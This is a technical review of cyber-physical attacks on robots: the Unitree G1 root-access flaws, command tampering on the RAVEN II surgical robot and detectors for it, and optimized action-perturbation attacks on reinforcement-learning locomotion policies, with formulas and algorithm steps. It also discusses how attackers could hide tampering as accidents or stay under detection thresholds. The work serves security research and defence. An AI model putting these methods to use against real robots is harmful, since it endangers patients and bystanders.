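Several research groups have run learned policies on the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth interface used to set up Wi-Fi on Unitree's robots. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the flaw gives an attacker within radio range root access, meaning unrestricted control of the onboard computer. The flaw affected the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds, and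 one infected robot could infect others nearby. National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official US record of the flaw, notes that these models share firmware.

The researchers had contacted Unitree as early as May 2025, and the company reportedly stopped responding in July, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber. After the disclosure, Unitree acknowledged the problems on 29 September and said it had completed most of the fixes and would release updates, according to Particle News' *Researchers Expose UniPwn Flaws Letting Hackers Seize Unitree Robots and Spread Infections*.

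On 27 August 2026, a disclosure described two more ways to gain control of the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid for education and research. One works from a nearby network and the other from within Bluetooth range. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the Bluetooth route can give root access on the robot's "Locomotion PC", which, judging by its name, handles walking. In July, Unitree had fixed a related flaw in its cloud service that let one owner reach other people's G1s. The Hacker News could not verify that any firmware release fixes the two newer flaws.

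Root access to the computer that handles walking would very probably let an attacker change joint commands. The attacker could also reach the policy, the sensor readings and the logs. The disclosures concern control of the computer, but don't describe a robot that moved wrongly because somebody altered its commands.

### Moving the robot before something corrects it

An attacker who is already on the control link has little trouble changing a command in time. RAVEN II's control loop runs 1,000 times a second, and Alemzadeh and colleagues' attack added an average of 2.3 microseconds when it altered a motor command, or 0.23% of a cycle. A walking policy that runs at 50 hertz has 20 times as long between commands.

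In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to recordings of the RAVEN II robot and found that its three positioning joints take 9 to 26 milliseconds to complete 90 percent of a sudden commanded movement. An altered position command that lasts one millisecond therefore hardly moves the arm.

An altered command also has to outlast any correction. In the experiments by Alemzadeh and colleagues, small errors in the motor commands had no effect on the robot's position unless they lasted more than 64 milliseconds, because the PID controller corrected the resulting motion on every cycle. With larger errors, an attacker had some chance of causing a harmful jump in 2 to 16 milliseconds without setting off the robot's checks.

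This protection depends on where the attacker intervenes. RAVEN II's PID controller could correct the altered torques because it measured the motion they caused and still had the right target. A joint controller cannot correct an altered target, so on most legged robots the correction is left to the policy.

Safety limits stop some of the cruder attacks. When Bonaci and colleagues commanded movements that were too large or too fast, RAVEN II clipped the motor currents and the arms slowed down. A single, more extreme command could trigger an emergency stop, and repeating it could keep the robot from restarting. Stopping isn't always safe, since a surgeon may need the instrument to respond, and a drone falls if it cuts its motors.

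Fixed limits also miss many harmful commands because they do not depend on what the arm is doing at the time. Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore built a detector that predicts the motion each command would cause. It uses a mathematical model of the motors and the three joints that position the instrument to calculate the next positions and velocities from the current state and the new motor command. The detector needs 0.011 milliseconds per cycle. They aimed to catch any command that would move the instrument's tip by more than 1 millimetre within 1 to 2 milliseconds, a limit based on advice from surgeons.

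The team set the alarm thresholds using 600 fault-free runs, in which only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of values exceeded them. To reduce false alarms, the detector reacts only when motor acceleration, motor velocity and joint velocity all exceed their thresholds. It can then hold the robot in its last safe state or trigger an emergency stop. The team compared the detector with RAVEN II's existing checks in 1,925 simulated attacks on the surgeon's inputs and 1,361 on the motor commands.

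| Altered signal | Method | Harmful cases detected | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's inputs | New detector | 89.8% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| Surgeon's inputs | Existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| Motor commands | New detector | 99.8% | 11.8% | 92.0% |
| Motor commands | Existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% | 90.7% |

The detector missed far fewer harmful changes but raised more false alarms, and overall accuracy rose by only a few points. The added false alarms are a serious drawback in an operating theatre, where one can halt a procedure. The best place for such a detector is directly before the motors, where an attacker has the least chance to change a command after the check. RAVEN II's interface board has only a small 8-bit processor at that point, so Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest using separate, trusted hardware.

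### Which of these robots ran learned policies

| Robot | Did somebody alter commands in transit? | What chose the commands? |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEN II, Bonaci and colleagues | Yes, on the network | A person |
| RAVEN II, Alemzadeh and colleagues | Yes, between the safety check and the motors | A person, or recordings of one |
| ABB IRB140, Quarta and colleagues | No, they changed settings | A stored program |
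| Uncrewed plane, Dayanıklı and colleagues | Yes, in the motor signals | Later summaries mention no learned policy |
| Unitree robots, 2025 and 2026 | No reported case | Not specified |
| Drone, Salehi and Pattabiraman | Yes, with access assumed | A learned policy |

None of these cases combines a demonstrated break-in, altered commands and a learned policy. The G1 comes closest, because researchers have run learned policies on it and security specialists have gained root access to it, but in separate work.

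The evidence about access applies fairly well to learned policies, because a USB connection or a motor wire delivers a command the same way whether a surgeon or a neural network issued it. The evidence about physical effects applies less well, because those effects depend on how the controller reacts. A policy running at 50 hertz can respond within a few hundredths of a second, much faster than a person. But the students who faced inverted arms worked out what had happened and reversed their own movements, which a policy with fixed weights and no memory can't do. If an attacker reverses the sign of such a policy's commands, each attempt to correct an error makes the error larger.

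### Why an attacker might not simply take over

The sceptic's objection raised earlier covers more than crashing the robot, since an attacker who can write every command could drive it at will. Alemzadeh and colleagues raised a version of this objection when they asked why the attacker does not "simply kill the robot". They answered that the attacker would want to conceal the attack. Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration describe patients injured when surgical instruments moved unexpectedly because of faults or human error. A deliberate jump of the arm would look much the same, so investigators might never suspect an attack.

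Attackers in a factory may also need to go unnoticed. Quarta and colleagues describe one who wants to put small defects into a competitor's products, which works only if the arm keeps running and nobody inspects it. Slow changes are particularly hard to notice. Zhang and colleagues added simulated false movements to RAVEN II recordings and tested a detector that examines 0.227 seconds of motion at a time. It could usually recognize a sudden shift of 0.019 degrees, but a steady drift had to reach 0.174 degrees within that window. A drift below about 0.77 degrees per second would therefore escape it, and at 0.7 degrees per second a joint would be 7 degrees off after ten seconds. These figures come from altered recordings, so they don't account for a surgeon or policy steering the arm back.

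Still, an attacker who has taken over completely can also make small changes, and has a reason to if the attack must stay hidden. The objection is weaker when the attacker has limited control. On an authenticated network link, an outsider can delay or drop commands but can't write new ones. Interference on one servo's wire alters one entry of the command, while the policy still controls the other joints. On RAVEN II, an attacker on the network who wants anything other than a halt has to stay below the level that triggers an emergency stop. Constraints like these would give the budget b a physical meaning that an arbitrary norm lacks.

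A complete takeover also requires a replacement controller. Cutting the commands is enough to make a humanoid fall, but walking it to a chosen place takes a controller that can keep it upright. The victim's policy already does that, so an attacker can use it by adding a small δ to its commands. An attacker with root access may find it easier to steer a robot like the Booster T1 by forging its joystick commands, without tampering with its joint commands.

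The attacker may also want investigators to blame the policy. Bonaci and colleagues raise a similar problem for surgeons, whose legal responsibility becomes unclear when somebody else may have altered their commands. Shifting blame to a learned policy works only if the robot keeps no reliable record of the policy's outputs, because an intact log would lead investigators to suspect the control link or the motors instead. An attacker with root access could falsify the log, but that attacker has already taken over the robot.

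The objection therefore holds for several of the break-ins described above. An attacker with root access to a Unitree robot doesn't need an optimized perturbation to make it fall over, nor does one who only wants to stop RAVEN II. The objection fails when the attacker can reach only a motor wire, a single joint or the timing of an encrypted link. Interference with motor signals is the clearest demonstrated example, but even there the attacker may lack the precision that calculated perturbations require. Flying a plane with false commands takes less precision than setting each joint's δ to a chosen value 50 times a second.

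## Perturbations computed to lower the reward

In their 2019 paper, Lee and colleagues treated the choice of what to write to the control link as an optimization problem, in which the attacker looks for the perturbation within a given budget that leaves the victim with the least total reward. In their myopic attack, the attacker plans one step at a time, with a fixed budget b for each step. In their look-ahead attack, the attacker simulates the next H steps and divides a larger budget B among them. Both attacks require access to the victim's neural network. Other researchers have since found harmful perturbations without that access by running thousands of simulations.

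### The myopic attack

At step t, the attacker looks for the δ_t that minimizes

R(s_t, a_t + δ_t) + R(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + R(s_T, a_T), where ‖δ_t‖ ≤ b

T is the last step of the episode, and the victim chooses every command after the first. The sum also includes the later rewards, although Wu and colleagues describe this attack as minimizing the immediate reward. The attack is myopic because the attacker plans each perturbation as if it were the last, even though it attacks again at the next step.

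Apart from the discount factor, this sum is the Q-function evaluated at the altered command, a_t + δ_t. An attacker who has the victim's Q-function can therefore skip simulating the rest of the episode. The gradient ∇Q lists how fast Q changes with each entry of the command, and the attacker takes a step of size η in the direction that lowers it:

â = a_t − η ∇Q(s_t, a_t)

δ = â − a_t

If δ is too large, the attacker projects it, replacing it with the nearest perturbation within the budget. Under an l2 limit, projection shortens δ to length b and keeps its direction. Under an l1 limit, it shrinks every entry by the same amount and sets any entry smaller than that amount to zero, so the attacker alters fewer joints. The attacker can also take several gradient steps before projecting.

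### A stand-in for the reward

Lee and colleagues attacked a double deep Q-network (DDQN) and a PPO policy. The DDQN learns a Q-function and picks the command with the highest value. PPO has no Q-function, because its critic estimates only V and takes no command as input. For PPO they instead used the probability density that the policy assigns to each command, assuming that a likely command is a good one, and training does push the policy toward making good commands likely.

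Still, the density is a crude substitute. PPO policies for continuous commands usually put out a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ for each entry. The logarithm of its density is, up to a constant,

−Σ (aᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)

Lowering the policy's probability density at the command moves the command away from the mean, fastest in the entries that the policy varies least. But the density is symmetric about the mean. If the mean knee target is 0.5 radian, then 0.4 and 0.6 are equally unlikely, even if one stiffens the leg and the other makes it buckle. The direction of the attack therefore depends on which side of the mean the victim's sampled command falls on. If the victim always issues the mean, the gradient is zero and gives no direction.

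The DDQN results have a similar weakness. A DDQN normally chooses from a short list of commands, so Lee and colleagues adapted it to continuous ones with Normalized Advantage Functions, a method that models Q as a smooth hill with its peak at the preferred command. The hill can be steeper in one entry than in another, but it must fall equally in opposite directions from the peak. An attacker with a more accurate Q-function could probably do more damage with the same budget.

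Lee and colleagues support their method with a theorem that projected gradient descent with noisy gradients comes close to a local minimum with high probability, provided the objective is smooth and bounded and the noise is independent from step to step with an average of zero. They acknowledge that they could not verify the independence. It is doubtful because a fixed network that misjudges a command in some state misjudges it the same way every time, so its errors need not average out. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a local minimum, and a quite different perturbation might do better.

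### The look-ahead attack

The look-ahead attacker chooses a whole sequence Δ = [δ_t, δ_{t+1}, …] for the next H steps. The objective is to minimize the sum of the rewards in this window, where every command is altered, and the rewards after it, where none is. The limit is a budget over the whole window, ‖Δ‖ ≤ B. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Copy the victim and its simulator, bring the copy to the robot's present state and run it H steps ahead.
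2. At each simulated step, compute a raw perturbation by gradient descent, as in the myopic attack.
3. Measure the size of each raw perturbation and project the list of sizes onto the budget B. This gives every step a budget of its own.
4. Project each raw perturbation onto the budget for its step.
5. Add only the first perturbation to the robot's real command. Subtract its size from B, shorten the window by one step and start again from the robot's new state.

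When the window closes, B and H return to their starting values. Replanning at every step reduces the effect of any drift between the robot's actual path and the simulated one. Engineers use the same idea in receding-horizon control, where a controller plans several moves, carries out the first and plans again.

Steps 3 and 4 are the two projections. Suppose that H = 5 and B = 3, and that the raw perturbations have sizes 2.0, 1.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Their total is 4.4, which exceeds B. With an l1 limit over time, projection subtracts the same number from each size, stopping at zero, to bring the total down to 3. Here the number is 0.3. The comparable myopic attacker gets b = B/H = 0.6 for every step.

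| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw size | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| Look-ahead, B = 3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Myopic, up to 0.6 per step | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

With these raw sizes, the myopic attacker can't use its full budget, because the last three perturbations are below the cap. A larger η would fix that, but the attacker still couldn't move any of the budget to the first two steps, where it matters most.

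The second projection then scales each perturbation to the size allotted to its step. If the first raw perturbation is (1.6, −1.2), its l2 size is 2.0, and shrinking it to 1.7 gives (1.36, −1.02). After applying it, the attacker has 1.3 left for the remaining steps. If the simulation was accurate, replanning subtracts 0.3 from the remaining sizes again and produces the same plan.

An l2 limit over time scales all the perturbation sizes by a common factor, so no step drops to zero. The published pseudocode subtracts each perturbation from the budget B, so the total over a window can't exceed 3 under either norm. Without that subtraction, an l2 budget of 3 would allow 1.34 on each of five steps, or 6.7 in total, which would make the comparison with the myopic attack unfair.

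The attacker plans ahead less than the objective suggests. In the pseudocode, the simulated copy moves forward with the victim's unaltered commands, so the attacker plans later perturbations for a path the robot will no longer follow once the earlier ones are applied. Each raw perturbation also comes from the gradient at its own step, so the method doesn't search for combinations, such as a small early push that makes a later one far more harmful. Looking ahead mainly helps the attacker divide the budget better over time.

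It also takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues replayed the whole episode from the beginning at every step to bring the copy to the right state. They expected that direct access to the simulator's state, or observations of a real machine, would make the replay unnecessary. On a real robot with a 50-hertz policy, the attacker would have 20 milliseconds to estimate the robot's state, simulate H steps and compute the perturbation.

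### Results on simulated machines

The main experiments used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land gently on a pad. Its command has two values, for vertical and sideways thrust. Lee and colleagues tested windows of 5 and 10 steps with B set to 3, 4 and 5, and ran ten episodes for each combination. They compared both attacks with random perturbations of the same size as the myopic ones.

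With B = 3 and H = 5, only the look-ahead attack lowered the PPO lander's reward. With B = 5 and H = 5, the myopic attack also had a visible effect, but the look-ahead attack's effect was severe. Attacks with H = 10 generally did less damage because the same B had to cover twice as many steps.

These perturbations are large. In the standard version of Lunar Lander, each command value runs from −1 to 1, so a myopic attacker with a budget of 0.6 can shift an engine's setting by 30 percent of its full range at every step. The look-ahead attacker can concentrate enough of its budget on one step to move a setting from one end of the range nearly to the other. The experiments show that the timing of a given total perturbation matters, but they provide little evidence about attacks that an operator would overlook.

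According to the caption to the paper's main results, the look-ahead attack's advantage becomes more evident as the budget B grows. But in a separate test over a wider range of budgets, the advantage shrank as B grew, because both attacks approached the most damage they can do. Both could be true if the advantage first rises and then falls, though the text doesn't explain the difference.

With B = 4 and H = 5, the attack perturbed the vertical engine more than the sideways engines in all but one of the episodes shown. In one episode, the lander touched down, took off again and hovered until time ran out, using fuel and losing reward. Late in that episode, the attacker altered only the vertical thrust, because pushing the craft sideways would not have lowered the reward further. The DDQN lander was also most vulnerable in the vertical direction, and a simulated two-legged walker was most vulnerable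 at its left hip. Lee and colleagues suggest using the attack to find the actuators that most need protection.

The DDQN lander instead crashed almost at once. A crash ended the episode before the lander could lose much more reward, so it could lower the total reward less than a long, wasteful hover would. An attacker who wants a crash would need to aim for one, as in the targeted attacks that Lee and other colleagues developed a year later.

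With an l1 limit on its budget over time, the attacker struck hard on a few steps. In one plotted l1 episode, the PPO lander received no perturbations after step 30. With an l2 limit, the attacker struck more weakly but more often, and surprisingly did more damage. Lee and colleagues explain that the lander could recover between strong perturbations, for instance by firing its main engine again in time to break its fall, whereas steady interference kept pushing it further off course.

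*Keep on Going* takes the opposite view for humanoids, and its attacker saves a limited number of interventions for critical moments. Both findings can hold if the machines fail differently. A lander high above the ground has time to correct a bad command, but a humanoid that has lost its footing may not. The l1 attacker also chooses its moments by the size of a rough gradient, which is a weaker guide than what a trained attacker has learned.

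The look-ahead attack was also generally stronger on the other simulated machines. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, lost reward under the myopic attack even at B = 2, while Hopper, a one-legged jumper, got through some episodes unharmed. A PPO-trained walker had learned to bend one knee and drag itself along with the other leg, an ungainly but stable gait that left the attacker little to exploit.

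DDQN agents lost more reward than PPO agents on both the lander and the two-legged walker. Lee and colleagues conjecture that PPO's random variation during training makes it more robust to disturbed commands. They didn't test this explanation, and later results for other algorithms fit it poorly.

Researchers have since applied gradient attacks to teams of learning agents. *SAJA* (2025) splits one budget between the agents' observations and their commands. A perturbation of 0.03 on each had about the same effect as 0.08 on commands alone, and 0.048 on observations with 0.012 on commands matched 0.10 on commands alone. The paper argues that two small changes are harder to notice than one large one. That is plausible for a detector that monitors a single signal, but the attacker needs access to both the sensors and the control link. The combined budget also adds observation and command perturbations,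 which have different units.

### Searching without gradients

A physics simulator usually supplies no gradient, and an outsider may not have the victim's network. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, therefore searched for harmful perturbations using only the rewards from simulated walks. They were concerned with damaged motors and modelling errors more than with intruders, so they looked for a perturbation that stays the same for the whole walk. Each joint i gets one number δᵢ, and the motor receives the torque

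ã_{i,t} = (1 + δᵢ) a_{i,t}, where |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here δᵢ is a fraction of the command, so the amount added at step t is δᵢa_{i,t}. With ε = 0.5, a joint gets between 0.5 and 1.5 times the torque the policy outputs, so the perturbation cannot reverse the torque's direction.

This form is much easier for an attacker to deliver than Lee and colleagues' perturbations, because the attacker computes everything beforehand and doesn't have to read or recalculate anything while the robot walks. Changing a motor's gain once, as researchers did on an ABB industrial arm, could have a similar effect.

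Otomo and colleagues judged each candidate by its average reward over 100 simulated walks and compared three ways of searching. Random search draws perturbations blindly and keeps the worst. Numerical gradient descent changes one joint's number slightly, measures how much the average reward changes, repeats this for every joint and then moves all the numbers downhill. Differential evolution keeps a population of candidates and improves it in rounds:

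1. For each candidate, take the most harmful perturbation found so far and add a scaled difference between two randomly chosen members of the population.
2. Mix the result with the candidate, taking each joint's number from the new version with a probability of about 70 percent.
3. Clip all numbers to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Simulate the mixture, and let it replace the candidate if the robot earns no more reward than before.

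Early on, the population is scattered and the differences between candidates are large, so the search covers a wide area. As the candidates gather around a good solution, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer.

The team tested two simulated walkers trained with PPO. Ant has four legs and eight joints, and Humanoid has two legs and seventeen joints. The search for Ant used 120 candidates, so one round took at least 12,000 walks. Each method was given 1,250 minutes (nearly 21 hours) for Ant and 2,250 minutes (37.5 hours) for Humanoid. Nobody could run such a search on a physical robot, so this black-box attack, too, requires having the victim and a good simulator to practise on.

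On Ant, differential evolution found the most harmful perturbation and settled on it fastest. At ε = 0.3 and above, the reward fell sharply over 1,000 test walks. The worst perturbation at ε = 0.5 was lopsided:

| Leg | Hip torque | Ankle torque |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1% | +9% |
| 2 | +44% | +35% |
| 3 | +33% | +45% |
| 4 | +49% | +47% |

Three legs became much stronger and one hardly changed. The fourth leg, which did most of the work in Ant's gait, pushed too hard against the ground and tipped the robot over. Wear usually weakens a motor, so ordinary ageing wouldn't produce this walker's worst case, and a test that only weakened the motors would have missed it.

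Humanoid's reward barely changed at any perturbation strength up to 0.5. Otomo and colleagues suggest that it fell so often in training that it learned to stay up, or that joint torques affect its walk less because it has fewer feet on the ground, but they tested neither idea. The search may also have failed, since differential evolution did no better on Humanoid than random guessing, and seventeen joints leave far more combinations to try than eight.

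The reward could also hide some damage. Humanoid earns 5 points per step for not having fallen, plus 3 for each metre per second of forward speed, minus some penalties. At 1 metre per second, most of its reward comes from staying upright, so a robot that stumbles without falling loses relatively little. The result is evidence that rescaling this Humanoid's torques is not an easy way to make it fall, but it doesn't cover perturbations that change from step to step.

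### Tree search during training

*Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes LCBT (Lower Confidence Bound Tree), an action-poisoning attack. It alters commands while the agent is still learning, so that the agent ends up with a policy the attacker chose. LCBT often appears in the literature beside attacks that perturb actions to lower the reward, but its purpose is different.

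The attacker picks a target policy and a tolerance around the commands that policy would give. When the learner's command falls within the tolerance, the attacker lets it through. Otherwise the attacker replaces it with the command that leads to the lowest return. The learner therefore gets low returns when it departs from the target behaviour, so it learns that behaviour. The attack cannot work if the target is the worst possible policy, because the attacker then has no worse command to substitute.

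An attacker who knows the environment fully can calculate the worst command. LCBT is for one who sees only states, commands and rewards. It divides the range of commands in two, then divides the halves, and so on, which produces a tree whose branches stand for ever smaller regions. For each region the attacker keeps an estimate Q̂ of the return and a pessimistic lower bound

L = Q̂ − c − e_s − e_a

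where c covers the uncertainty from having few samples, e_s the error from grouping similar states together, and e_a the error from letting one command represent a whole region. To choose a replacement, the attacker follows the branch with the lower bound down to the end of the tree. A region that the attacker has hardly tried has a large c and hence a low L, so the search explores it before ruling it out. Once c has shrunk to about the size of e_a, the attacker splits the region in two.

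Luo and colleagues measure the attacker's effort by the number of commands altered, and a replacement may be of any size within the allowed range. They prove that this number grows more slowly than the number of training steps, as long as the learner adapts well enough to a changing environment. The proportion of altered commands therefore falls towards zero as training goes on. Once the learner has adopted the target policy, the attacker no longer needs to alter its commands.

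The experiments used a slider on a rail and a vehicle on a plane, both much simpler than a walking robot, with episodes of ten steps. After 400,000 steps of training under attack, the slider's PPO policy produced commands within the tolerance 99.5 percent of the time. After 800,000 steps, the vehicle's commands were within the tolerance 98.6 percent of the time with TD3, which trains a policy alongside two Q-functions, but only 70.7 percent with DDPG, an older, related algorithm.

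The method would be hard to scale up because the attacker has to divide the states into groups, and the bound on the attack's cost grows with the number of groups. Luo and colleagues use 16 groups for the slider's single dimension and 81 for the vehicle's two, or nine for each of the vehicle's dimensions. At nine per dimension, the 47 inputs of the Booster T1's policy would need about 7 × 10⁴⁴ groups. The same tree could in principle search for the worst command against a trained policy that no longer changes, but Luo and colleagues don't test that use.

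### Controllers trained from recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded states, commands and rewards, without letting it act during training. This prevents many falls on a real robot, but the policy is never trained on what happens when its own commands go wrong. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, used the differential evolution attack to measure how much this matters.

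They trained three offline algorithms on recordings and compared them with three online ones, which learn by acting in the simulator. The robots were Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant. The perturbation again multiplied each joint's torque by a fixed factor, with ε = 0.3 for Hopper and Half-Cheetah and 0.5 for Ant. "Expert" recordings came from well-trained policies and "medium" ones from partly trained policies. Each reward below is the average for three algorithms, with 1,000 trials for each algorithm. The last column gives the reward under attack as a share of the reward without it.

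| Robot and training | No perturbation | Random | Adversarial | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, offline, expert | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 | 15% |
| Hopper, offline, medium | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 | 37% |
| Hopper, online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 | 14% |
| Half-Cheetah, offline, expert | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 | 6% |
| Half-Cheetah, offline, medium | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 | 59% |
| Half-Cheetah, online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 | 58% |
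| Ant, offline, expert | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 | below zero |
| Ant, offline, medium | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 | 43% |
| Ant, online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 | 25% |

Random perturbations of the same maximum strength did far less harm than the optimized ones in every row.

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline training makes policies more vulnerable than online training, but their results support this only for Half-Cheetah and Ant with expert recordings. On Hopper with the same recordings, the attack severely reduced the reward of both kinds of policy, by about the same share. On all three robots, policies trained offline on medium recordings kept at least as large a share of their reward as the online policies did, so the choice of recordings seems to matter more than offline training itself.

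The team favours the explanation that less skilled policies get into more varied situations, so their recordings cover more of what a disturbed robot goes through. Another possible explanation is that policies trained on medium data move more slowly and have more room for error, which would fit Half-Cheetah, where the reward without an attack fell by half. Results from mixed recordings help to separate the two explanations. Trained on expert and medium data together, Ant earned 4,323 without a perturbation, nearly as much as with expert data alone, yet its reward under attack rose from −1,280 to 1,459. Slower movement can't explain much of that increase, so it probably comes from the more varied data.

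Altering only the recorded commands didn't help. When Ayabe and colleagues applied the adversarial perturbation to the commands in the expert data, Half-Cheetah's reward without any attack fell from 10,814 to 857. They left the recorded outcomes unchanged, so the data paired each altered command with the outcome of the original command.

*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) traces the problem to a safeguard in offline training. An offline algorithm can't test commands that are missing from its data, and it tends to overestimate their value. Most methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded commands. But to deliver torque a through a motor that multiplies every command by 1 + δ, the policy must command a/(1 + δ). If the motor delivers half the torque, the policy must command twice as much,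 which may lie far outside the recorded data, so the safeguard discourages the command that would compensate. Full compensation becomes impossible once the required command exceeds the allowed range.

The 2024 results are also relevant to Lee and colleagues' conjecture that random variation in training makes PPO robust. Among the online algorithms, PPO lost 12 percent of its reward under attack on Half-Cheetah, while TD3 lost 48 percent and SAC lost 63 percent. On Ant, PPO lost 53 percent, TD3 87 percent and SAC 84 percent. On Hopper, all three collapsed, and PPO earned the least. PPO does seem to be more robust on some robots, but randomness alone doesn't explain why, because SAC's policy also chooses its commands partly at random, and SAC did about as badly as TD3, whose policy is deterministic.

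## Treating the victim and its world as one environment

A gradient attack computes each perturbation without accounting for later steps, and differential evolution finds one rescaling of the torques that stays the same for a whole walk. To get perturbations that respond to what the robot is doing, an attacker can train an adversarial policy, a second neural network that chooses them. The same algorithms that trained the robot can train this network, because the attacker can treat a victim whose weights no longer change as part of the physics.

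### Folding the victim into the transition rule

Suppose the victim has fixed weights and no memory, so the probability π(a | s) that it issues command a depends only on the present state s. The attacker picks a perturbation δ within the budget b. The probability that the robot ends up in state s′ is then

P̂(s′ | s, δ) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, clip(a + δ))

For each command the victim might issue, the formula multiplies the chance of that command by the chance that its altered version takes the robot to s′, and adds up the results. With continuous commands the sum becomes an integral. The attacker's expected reward follows the same pattern:

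R̂(s, δ) = Σ_a π(a | s) r(s, clip(a + δ))

Here r is the reward the attacker chooses, such as 1 for a fall, or −R to lower the victim's own reward. Both P̂ and R̂ depend only on s and δ, so they define the attacker's environment, an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are perturbations. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* defines this process for an l∞ budget and r = −R.

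These formulas describe an attacker who chooses δ before seeing the command. Someone on the control link can usually read the command first. That makes no difference if the victim always issues the same command in a given state, but if it samples its commands at random, the attacker's state has to be the pair (s, a):

P̂(s′, a′ | s, a, δ) = P(s′ | s, clip(a + δ)) π(a′ | s′)

The next pair still depends only on the present pair and δ, so the process is still Markov.

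McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version that covers tampering with the state, the observation, the command and the reward, alone or in any combination. They split each control step into four smaller steps, one for each point where the attacker can intervene. To rule out one kind of tampering, they allow only the unaltered value at that point. The attacker collects a reward only on every fourth small step, so they use a discount factor of γ^(1/4) per small step, which compounds to γ over a full control step.

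They show that some optimal attack needs no randomness and no memory beyond the current control step, and that an attacker can compute it in time polynomial in the number of states, observations, commands and rewards. This guarantee helps with small problems that have countable states. A humanoid's joint angles and speeds are continuous, and even a coarse grid over them would have far too many cells. For such a robot, the proof shows that reinforcement learning is the right kind of tool, but doesn't guarantee that it will find the best attack.

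### Training without the victim's weights

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns from records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. To collect one such record for the attacker:

1. The simulator supplies the robot's state.
2. The victim computes its command a.
3. The adversarial policy outputs a perturbation δ.
4. The simulator executes clip(a + δ) and moves the robot.
5. The attacker's reward function scores the result.

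PPO can then update the adversarial policy just as it would update a walking policy. The update uses only the adversarial policy's own probabilities and the recorded rewards, so it needs no derivative of the victim or the simulator. The victim could be an encrypted file or a hand-written controller, as long as it returns a command when given an observation. The attacker still needs a copy of the victim and has to run it millions of times.

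### A corridor with four cells

A small example shows what the attacker learns. A robot moves along a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 3 from left to right. Cell 0 is a hazard and cell 3 is the robot's goal. The episode ends when the robot reaches either one. The robot starts in cell 1 and always commands a step to the right. Before each step, the attacker can wait or interfere. Interference reverses the step with probability 0.3 and otherwise has no effect.

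If interference is free, the attacker should always try it. Let V₁ and V₂ be the chances of reaching the hazard from cells 1 and 2. Then

V₁ = 0.3 + 0.7 V₂ and V₂ = 0.3 V₁

which gives V₁ = 0.3 / 0.79, or about 0.38.

Now suppose the attacker gets a reward of 1 for reaching the hazard and a penalty for each attempt. The table shows the attacker's expected total reward from the start.

| Cost per attempt | Interfere in cells 1 and 2 | Interfere only in cell 1 |
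|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.380 | 0.300 |
| 0.05 | 0.272 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.165 | 0.200 |

The attacker should interfere in both cells if the penalty per attempt is 0.05, but only in cell 1 if it is 0.1. Interfering in cell 2 as well raises the chance of reaching the hazard by 0.08 but takes 1.15 more attempts on average, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.08/1.15, or about 0.069. If the penalty is above 0.3, the attacker should never interfere.

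The attacker can learn this timing without knowing the victim's rule or the probability of 0.3. Value iteration, a basic method for solving decision processes, shows how the solution develops from initial values of zero and a cost of 0.05. On the first pass, interfering in cell 1 is worth 0.25, while interfering in cell 2 does not seem worth the cost because no single step from there reaches the hazard. The second pass includes the 0.25 the attacker can expect from another chance if the robot is sent back to cell 1, so interfering in cell 2 is now worth −0.05 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.025. Further passes settle at 0.272 for cell 1 and 0.032 for cell 2.

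An attacker who treats every perturbation as the last completes only the first pass. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* shows how much this can matter by comparing attacks on larger simulated robots. One attack chooses perturbations that lower the value given by the victim's ordinary Q-function, which estimates future reward without further interference. Another does the same with a Q-function trained on the assumption that the attack continues. Each figure is the average reward per episode.

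| Robot and training | No attack | Random | Ordinary Q | Q that assumes further attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 2,964 | 2,429 | 540 | −114 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,324 | 4,283 | 2,511 | 1,319 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,180 | 2,916 | 1,551 | 1,473 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,548 | 5,447 | 3,435 | 719 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 1,938 | 740 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,155 | 2,145 | 1,110 | 621 |
| Half-Cheetah, TD3 | 9,745 | 8,985 | 5,984 | 2,941 |

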